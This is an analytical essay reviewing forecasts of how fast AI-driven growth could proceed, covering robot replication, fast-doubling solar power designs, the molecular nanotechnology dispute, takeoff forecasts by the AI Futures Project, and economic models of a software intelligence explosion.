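The number of robots should double faster as robots get cheaper to make. Forethought expects it to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, and puts the figure at three for the economy as a whole. With that figure and an initial doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, doubling every six and a half weeks.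 Reaching that pace would take almost nine years if the robots had to double five times before each doubling of the growth rate, and less than two years if they had to double only once.

Rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions, and Forethought uses this rate as a cautious guide to how fast machines could ever copy themselves. Fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI rightly calls this kind of comparison weak evidence, because neither animal can make a machine tool.

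Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar initial figure from much more detailed data, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, keeps the production methods of 2017 and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Physical output would double about once a year. Raising the cost of the robots and chips tenfold makes little difference, because they are a small part of total output. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with electricity at today's costs would bring it close to two years.

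Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. More factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

The early years would be slower. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, because there are few robots now and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Denain and Rivière (2026) examine this stage in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each contains 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

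Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoid robots soared at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of human-level AI. Denain and Rivière's estimate is lower partly because they assume human managers and no help from the robots. Even 10 million a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

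All these estimates depend mainly on how long machinery takes to reproduce itself and what share of output people choose to reinvest. They depend little on thinking far above human level. Binder assumes none, and Forethought allows a factor of 2 to 4 for excellent management.

But the AI does need to be broadly competent. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, because some remote work requires real-time control and spatial reasoning. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, given how often robots still fail at ordinary household tasks. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. By the same reasoning, if people had to do one task in four, production could grow only fourfold, or two doublings.

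Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the tables can't show whether governments would allow the factories or what their owners would do with the output.

### A power supply that doubles in weeks

Binder then asks how much faster growth could be with better technology, starting with energy. Of all the sectors, energy limits growth most tightly at present. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, he works with the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, then for a payback time *T*

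doubling time ≥ *T* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × *T*

An all-electric economy using today's solar farms would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, so its power supply could double no faster than about every 13 months. Most of the material in a solar panel is there so that the panel can survive decades outdoors. Binder's design, which only has to last a year, is a thin plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre. At night, power comes from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron.

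With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, building the system takes about 0.90 megajoules per watt delivered. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers as much energy as was used to build it in about 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Cables, converters and the transmission line account for almost two-thirds of the construction energy, and the panels for only about a sixth.

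The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they have little time to repay it. Binder includes them with a second term. If *g* is the growth rate per day, the fastest possible growth satisfies

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

The first term is the share of energy that goes into the power system, and the second is the share that goes into the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days, with 44% of the energy going into factories. Including the time needed to process materials and build the plants raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with or without storage and long-distance transmission, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even when deliveries take up to twelve days at each stage.

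This is a limit for one sector, and the rest of the economy would probably be slower. In Binder's model of current industry, with factories running at emergency rates, output could double in about seven months. Making energy free would only cut that to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up with the new power system, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which have long supply chains that are hard to analyse from basic physics.

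Raw materials could also run short sooner than the design suggests. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, compared with 18 for the world today. At one doubling every 16 days, going from 18 to 100 would take about 40 days. Binder notes that seawater contains more iodine and that a design without caesium should be possible, but someone would have to develop these alternatives before the shortage.

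The energy needed to make materials dominates this estimate, and no amount of intelligence can reduce it below the thermodynamic minimum. At that minimum, the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system would be 3.4 days, about a third of Binder's figure. A much smarter designer could therefore cut the payback time by about a factor of three with more efficient processes, and perhaps further by using less material or shorter cables. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* credits Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since surpassed, with helping to develop the design.

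However, a design on paper is far from a working system. Researchers have run the proposed battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, well short of a year's 8,760. A smarter AI might find a faster way to test it, or a better catalyst. If the proposed catalyst failed, Binder's fallback would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single invention.

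### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would use tiny machines to assemble products, including more such machines, from individual atoms or molecules. No working prototype exists on which to base a cost estimate, so the debate is about how much anyone could learn without experiments.

A LessWrong comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. It mixes the proteins it gets back into a simple molecular assembler, which builds a better one, and so on. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the necessary physical tests would probably cause little delay, and that algae are already microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Algae prove that such factories can exist, but not that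 anyone can make one that builds whatever its owner wants.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the most developed proposal. In the early 2000s, a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build with diamond-like structures and planned to have commercial factories by 2030. Their first task was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a tiny tool, then pull the tool away, leaving the atoms behind. In a simulation, the atoms stuck to a germanium-tipped tool four times out of five and to a silicon-tipped tool every time. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

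Only one team in the project did experiments. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of its surface. They then switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and made a tiny mechanical switch. At the current rate of research, titotal would expect molecular factories to take at least 60 years, if they ever arrive.

The two simulations are better evidence for titotal's case than the ten months of failure in the laboratory. They gave different results for a single step involving two atoms, and nobody could look at the surface to see which was right. The laboratory work was one group's effort on a small budget, so it is weak evidence of what a thousand well-equipped laboratories could do.

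*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* argues more generally that molecular machines are hard to get right on the first try. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because every chip on it behaves predictably. Nobody has a catalogue of well-tested parts for molecular machines. The laws that govern them are known, but solving the equations exactly would take far too much computation, so designers must use approximations and check them against experiments. According to the essay, an AI might still succeed eventually, but people could delay this by years if they chose to.

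One reader replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold, since people told this reader in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. That is a good reason not to call a problem impossible just because today's methods can't solve it. But AlphaFold depended on earlier laboratory measurements, and no similar measurements exist for diamond machine parts. Another reply is that designers can allow for what they don't know, as engineers did when they built bridges before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. A superintelligence could add safety margins and try many designs at once. That would reduce the number of tests, though it's unclear whether a safety margin helps much when the possible failure is two atoms sticking to the wrong surface.

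A thought experiment from an online debate takes this disagreement to an extreme. Suppose 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers had perfect memories, never died and could think for a billion years. They could use 10³⁰ computer operations in total, about 30,000 years' work for a leading supercomputer, but could run effectively no useful experiments. The person who proposed the scenario gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing molecular machines that worked. The head of a company trying to build such machines said they would have no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

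The finger comparison is too pessimistic, because chemistry follows known laws and chemists have published a great deal of data. The company head's argument about computation is stronger. He thinks these reactions require accurate methods whose computation grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a million times more computing power handles a system only about seven times larger. Methods that need less computation exist, but without experiments the team couldn't tell which to trust for a reaction that nobody has observed.

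The team would do 10 trillion person-years of thinking. Amodei's imagined country of geniuses, which would do 500 million person-years of thinking a year, would need 20,000 years to match that. If even an optimist gives that much expert thought only a 40% chance of success, faster and more numerous experts are unlikely to succeed without a laboratory. A better kind of thinking might succeed, but only if the existing data contain enough information.

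The dispute narrows if the AI is allowed to run experiments. In the comments on titotal's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with a cooperative country behind them. He suggested estimating separately how much insight, experiment and computation the task needs, with each estimate spanning many orders of magnitude. He expected insight to be plentiful. He put the chance of some very powerful molecular factory at about 50%, a number he said he had more or less made up, and the chance of one made of diamond-like material at 5%. Even so, titotal guessed that the superintelligences would fail, because human technicians work at human speed and a fully automated laboratory would itself take years to build. Kokotajlo thought people could act as the AI's hands, and that such a laboratory might take less than a year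 or two.

Both therefore expect experiments or computation, rather than ideas, to limit the work, so an AI far above expert level would help most by needing fewer tests. Suppose laboratory work takes up half of titotal's 60 years. Even if the AI thought instantly, 30 years of experiments would remain. To finish in five years, it would have to do a sixth as many experiments or run them six times faster. If the work would really take 600 years, half of it in the laboratory, that factor of six would become 60.

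## Forecasts of the research needed, milestone by milestone

Kokotajlo's question assumed that a million superintelligences already existed. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how much research it would take to build the first one. The forecast is part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work. It begins when an AI company has automated its coding, and it assumes that the company gets no additional computing power for training after that.

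### Human-only years and the progress multiplier

The forecast has four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
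- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the company's best researcher, by twice the gap between the best and the median.
- An ASI has a lead of that kind in every cognitive task, measured against each whole profession.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's researchers would need if they kept the same computers and couldn't use the new AI to help them. These are human-only years. They then estimate the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. If a company with AI does in one week what its staff would otherwise do in five, the multiplier is 5. At a constant multiplier,

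calendar time = human-only years / progress multiplier

| Step | Human-only years: median (80% range) | Multiplier at the start | Median calendar time in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | 0.16 years |

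The ASI would have a multiplier of 2,000. The first row leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. The three medians add up to 118 years of human work, yet the forecast's median for completing all three steps is about one year.

At a constant multiplier of 250, the last step would take 95/250 = 0.38 years, or about five months. The low end of the range, 2.4 human-only years, would take about four days, and the high end would take 4,000 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the high end is probably too high, though they say progress could conceivably slow dramatically if the company couldn't add computing power.

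Their simulation gives a shorter median because the multiplier rises as the AI improves. If it rises exponentially from *M*₁ to *M*₂ over a step of *H* human-only years, the step takes

(*H*/*M*₁) × (1 − *M*₁/*M*₂) / ln(*M*₂/*M*₁)

years. For *H* = 95 and a rise from 250 to 2,000, this gives 0.16 years, or about two months, which matches the simulation. The simulated 80% range still runs from about four days to more than 100 years. Even that is too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known.

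### Where the numbers come from

The four-year estimate for the first step is based on a judgment about what a superhuman coder might still lack. If it only needs new training exercises, Kokotajlo and Lifland think people could build them in about two years. If the training also needs much more computation, or if someone first has to solve a scientific problem such as learning from less data, they guess it would take about five years. They expect years rather than decades because AI research got past many similar barriers in the previous decade.

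The 19 years come from a formula with guessed inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of total research improves AI's research ability by the same factor. They suppose that it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match the best one. Total research then grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about another 19 years.

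The result depends heavily on the guess of 5 years. If the guess were 10, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for it is 1 to 25 years, which gives results from 2.3 to almost 400 years. Nearly all of the 165-fold range in the table therefore comes from uncertainty about this number, which nobody has measured.

For the last milestone, they guess that an ASI is another 1.5 steps of this size above a superintelligent AI researcher, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5. The formula gives about 80 years for the middle values, and the simulation's median is 95. The million-year figure arises because the research required grows exponentially with the number of steps.

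The multipliers rely more on surveys, but those surveys were very small. The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is still a judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster while experiments take as long as before. The company could then give all its computing power to its best project for a while, run smaller experiments and catch more bugs before they ruin a result. Their guesses for these gains multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5.

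To estimate the multiplier of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that everyone at the company works 30 times faster, which leaves each person a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their usual pace if they lost 90% of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for leading companies, whose work needs more computation, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiply this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best researcher, then roughly halve the result because identical copies share blind spots, which gives 26.

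The factor of 2.5 is based on the estimates of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone matched the company's best researcher than if everyone matched its median one. A real company is already somewhere in between, so Kokotajlo and Lifland count half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

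A second method gives a speedup of 24, starting from five researchers' estimates of how much faster AI would progress with 30 fast copies of everyone at their company. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results were so close, but both include the same factor of 2.5, so they aren't independent. They also tried multiplying guesses about separate gains, as they had to get the speedup of 5 for the superhuman coder. That gave 417, which they set aside as too high, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to doubt the 5 as well.

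The 250 also comes from the survey of eight friends. Their median answer was that the best researcher is 3.25 times better than the median one, counting only research taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best, and 3.25² is about 10, so its multiplier is ten times 25, or 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 2,000 for an ASI by making a rough extrapolation and then using their judgment to lower it.

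Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. They expected it to need less human work (11.5 years instead of 19) but more calendar time (1 year instead of 0.3). Their medians imply an average speed-up of about 12 times, compared with about 60 in the simulation. Their forecasts apparently differed from the simulation more on how much AI would help than on how much work there was to do.

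Lifland himself thinks the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, he said it is hard to know how to ask anyone for such a number. Researchers can compare colleagues they have worked with, but nobody has seen what a fixed staff with fixed computers achieves in 19 years, let alone 95.

### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures Model

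In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, a simulation that lets computing power grow and treats coding and research taste as separate skills. It starts from an easier milestone, an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times faster or more numerous. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate the two skills, so it forecasts the automation of AI research but not what comes after.

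Faster coding can speed up research only so far, because the company has a limited number of computers for running experiments. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster in the model. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, so an AI with five times the taste gets five times as much from the same computers. Lifland therefore expects any very fast acceleration to come mostly from taste.

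Better taste can speed up its own improvement:

1. Taste multiplied by the number of experiments gives research effort, which accumulates into a stock of research.
2. The stock must grow by *β* orders of magnitude to make the software ten times as efficient.
3. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste by *m* orders of magnitude, and better taste produces more research effort.

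Progress accelerates on taste alone if *m* is greater than *β*, because taste then improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Growth models express a similar condition as returns to research effort, *r*, above 1. In the AI Futures Model, each doubling of research speed takes

2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before, if one ignores the ultimate limits of intelligence. With Lifland's median values in December, *β* was about 1.27 times *m*, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each had taken only about 70% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 1.6 years at the older rate and 13 years at the newer one. The full model is faster than this because computing power grows and coding keeps improving.

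Two estimates determine *m*. The first, the spread of research taste between a company's median and best researchers, comes mainly from surveys. The second is the slope, or how far AI moves up that spread for a given increase in effective compute. The AI Futures Project estimated the slope from how quickly AI has crossed the human range in other tasks. This replaced the guesses about human-only years with historical data and accounts for most of the change from the older forecast. But AI took 49 years to cross the human range in chess and one to two years on some recent tests, so the estimate depends on which tasks resemble research taste. The project estimates *β* by fitting its simulation to AI's actual progress since the 2010s.

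In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research had led Lifland to raise both estimates, the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the spread from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else changed, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer. Kokotajlo estimates the slope at 3. In the same formula, with a spread of 4, that makes each doubling 11% shorter than the last. A 30% difference in the slope is therefore enough to change whether research taste alone can sustain an acceleration.

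Researchers have only begun to measure research taste directly. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. For tasks without such answers, one standard is expert agreement. Anthropic's TASTE test has models judge AI safety research proposals and scores them by their agreement with experienced researchers, in cases where those researchers agree with each other. This kind of test can show that a model has reached expert level, but not that it is ten times better than the experts, because a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

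### The chances of a fast or slow step

Research taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations with Lifland's estimates, and 17% are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. Lifland adjusts the results for things the model leaves out:

| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's estimates | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
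| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

His main reason for the higher figures is that the model doesn't include AI speeding up chip design and production, or the economy as a whole. He raises the three-year figure the most, because hardware takes longer to improve than software. In the August 2026 interview, he gave a median of two years from automated coder to ASI, twice the median in *AI 2027*, and roughly a 20% chance that it would take more than about ten years.

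Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model's estimate of how fast this step would go less than its estimate of when the step would begin, because so few people have studied the subject. He expected little new evidence within a year and thought disputes about how to build such a model mattered more than any one number. One of his concerns was that the model treats computing power for experiments as the main limit, when the time needed to do work in sequence might matter too.

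The 2026 revisions partly addressed this. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made minor changes that slightly sped up Kokotajlo's version. The summer update made the step somewhat slower and very fast outcomes less likely, because the model now includes the time a company needs to retrain its AI after finding a better method. The earlier version let AI benefit from such discoveries immediately. A third forecaster on the project, Brendan, suspects there are more delays of this kind, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts. He also caps the length of many simulations at two, five or ten years to allow for faster hardware production.

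Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a somewhat longer estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. His "superhuman gap" starts when AI can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and ends when, in nine fields out of ten, some AI clearly outthinks the greatest human experts. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. His gap starts and ends at different points from Lifland's, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Their views are also not independent.

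Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI has automated AI research, software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. That is consistent with the estimate of 114 human-only years between a superhuman AI researcher and ASI, because recent progress has also relied on adding computers and staff every year. Without those additions, people would take much longer to make the same progress.

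### From AI research to medicine and factories

These forecasts are a weak guide to whether an ASI could develop a particular medicine or machine, because they cover only coding and AI research taste in detail. The AI Futures Project includes milestones for general ability but calculates them very roughly.

In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat extending superintelligence from AI research to every other cognitive task as only half the distance between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher, because they think many of the skills would transfer. If it were twice that distance instead, their formula would give about 350 human-only years for this last step rather than 80. With AI multiplying the pace of research by 250, the step would still take only 17 months. A poor guess about transfer would therefore change the forecast's dates little, as long as AI can learn the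 missing skills on a computer.

That condition is doubtful for physical work, where slow experiments also slow learning. The multiplier of 250 applies to software research, so it is no reason to expect an AI to gain laboratory experience 250 times faster than people do.

If Amodei is right that expert-level AI is enough, the required AI would arrive around nine months before ASI in Lifland's median case. The medians are about 1.25 years from an automated coder to AI that matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and two years from an automated coder to ASI. In the slow cases the gap could be decades, since the high ends of the ranges for the later steps are 380 and a million human-only years.

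*AI 2027* describes a very fast gain in AI ability, but even there the factories take longer to build than superintelligence takes to reach. As Lifland summarises the scenario for AXRP, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, and robots begin building more robots on a large scale in 2028. The AIs aren't confident that they could manage without people until 2030.

If research taste transferred to laboratory work, AI would need fewer experiments. According to the 2025 survey, a superintelligent AI researcher would learn about ten times as much from each experiment as the best human researcher. If it had the same advantage in biology and could think almost instantly, it could complete a project that is half thinking and half experiments 20 times faster. Fast thinking alone would only double the project's speed.

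## Growth models and company data on AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess how much research each milestone would need. Economists have approached a similar problem with historical data, comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They ask whether software progress would keep accelerating on fixed computing hardware if AI did its own research, a "software intelligence explosion", or whether it would fade as ideas became harder to find. The answer affects how hard it is to reach the level of intelligence needed to transform the physical world, but not how high that level is.

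### How AI research could speed itself up

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour and, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, *λ* is below 1. The other exponent, *β*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast each time the software's efficiency doubles.

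Once AI does all the research, labour grows with efficiency. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Progress therefore speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β* and fades if it is smaller. Economists usually express this through the returns to research effort, *r* = *λ*/*β*, so the dividing line is an *r* of 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient, and the company has four times as many AI researchers for the next round. If *r* is 0.5, the company has only 1.4 times as many, too few to keep up the pace.

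The first round would start with the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues expect. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. The computers could therefore run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

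Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three fields of AI research. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only range entirely above 1.

Averaging the three fields, Chan and colleagues get 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If *r* stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

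A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume *λ* is at most 1. If *λ* is set to 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes only modestly longer, about 23 months instead of 17. The value of *r* matters much more. The table assumes a *λ* of 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Total efficiency gain by then |
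|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 7.6 years | About 2 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 1 million times |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.2 years | 130 times |

With an *r* of 1.07, software would probably reach Forethought's estimated limit, a gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, before progress became ten times faster. So an *r* barely above 1 meets the mathematical condition for an explosion but does not produce anything like the sudden explosion people usually imagine.

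Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true *r* could be lower or higher than these estimates. Computing power grew rapidly in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computation than with a little. With hardware held fixed, *r* would then be lower than the historical figure. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. And economists have tested the model only on growth of a few percent a year.

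### Efficiency and capability

The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

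Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, it is

growth in efficiency / growth in research labour = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These are logarithmic rates, and they mean that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the leading companies' staff about 2.4-fold.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The returns are then

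(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The horizon grows at a rate of 1.93 a year, and software accounts for 0.46 of that growth. The figure 1.31 converts a longer horizon into less human work, and 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Without rounding, Tadepalli gets 3.45.

Tadepalli's 95% ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When he varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations, both conditions held in 49% of them. The capability condition alone held in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that the 49% is how often an explosion occurs across the range of published inputs, not the probability of one, which the data are too noisy to estimate precisely.

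Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Tadepalli averages four estimates of that rate, giving half the weight to the first. Dividing each estimate by 0.86 shows the result it would give by itself.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Returns if this estimate is right |
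|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on the science test GPQA, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computation needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

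The last row, the outlier, comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. That factor is probably too pessimistic as a guide to progress on fixed hardware, because a company that already had large computers would still have gained a great deal by inventing the transformer. But part of the gain in the other rows presumably came from growing scale, which would stop if hardware were fixed. Leaving out the last row would raise Tadepalli's central estimate from 1.07 to about 1.26.

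Growth in research effort, the other half of the ratio, may be just as uncertain. Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading companies, but he notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. If the companies' software gains depend largely on work done elsewhere, that slower rate may be the better measure. Using it would put the efficiency returns at about 4.4. Tadepalli's simulations don't include staff growth that low, so the true range is probably wider than his.

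The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. The 60% figure relies on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers it to 30% and the returns to about 1.4, still above 1. The assumption that longer horizons steadily remove human work is more doubtful. AI models can now finish very long programming tasks, but METR's staff found the models' designs for new tests useless. If good judgment doesn't come with longer horizons, capability could be the tighter limit.

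Tadepalli's model also treats an AI that outperforms the best people at a task as only more efficient at it. It therefore leaves out most of what the AI Futures Model attributes to superhuman research taste. Tadepalli's model doesn't account for the computing power that experiments need, either.

### How long each improvement takes

Taken literally, Chan and colleagues' equation implies that software becomes infinitely efficient after about 19 months. They agree that this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines what would stop it, concentrating on the generation time, which is how long AI takes to complete one cycle of finding an improvement, building it in and using the improved system for research.

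A 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this time matters. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times faster after four years, and from then on they get 16 times faster every year. That growth is still extraordinarily fast, but it is exponential, so the speed never becomes infinite.

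Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Larger gains from each generation can't make up for a minimum generation time. He thinks such a minimum is very likely, because improvements that take seconds, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, would soon run out if nothing else changed. Other improvements, such as better training or a new way to make chips, take months or decades.

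Chan and colleagues calculate that the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so progress at that pace would need either several doublings from each training run or many improvements that don't require retraining. Chan and colleagues note that companies can keep improving an existing model and that more efficient training takes less time, but they say it is unclear how far either can go.

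Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have four phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as automation shortens the cycle, settles into fast exponential growth once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. It could level off far below the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm of any kind, for instance, and training data may lack the information an AI needs in many fields. An explosion in AI research might therefore end before AI is smart enough to develop a particular medicine or machine.

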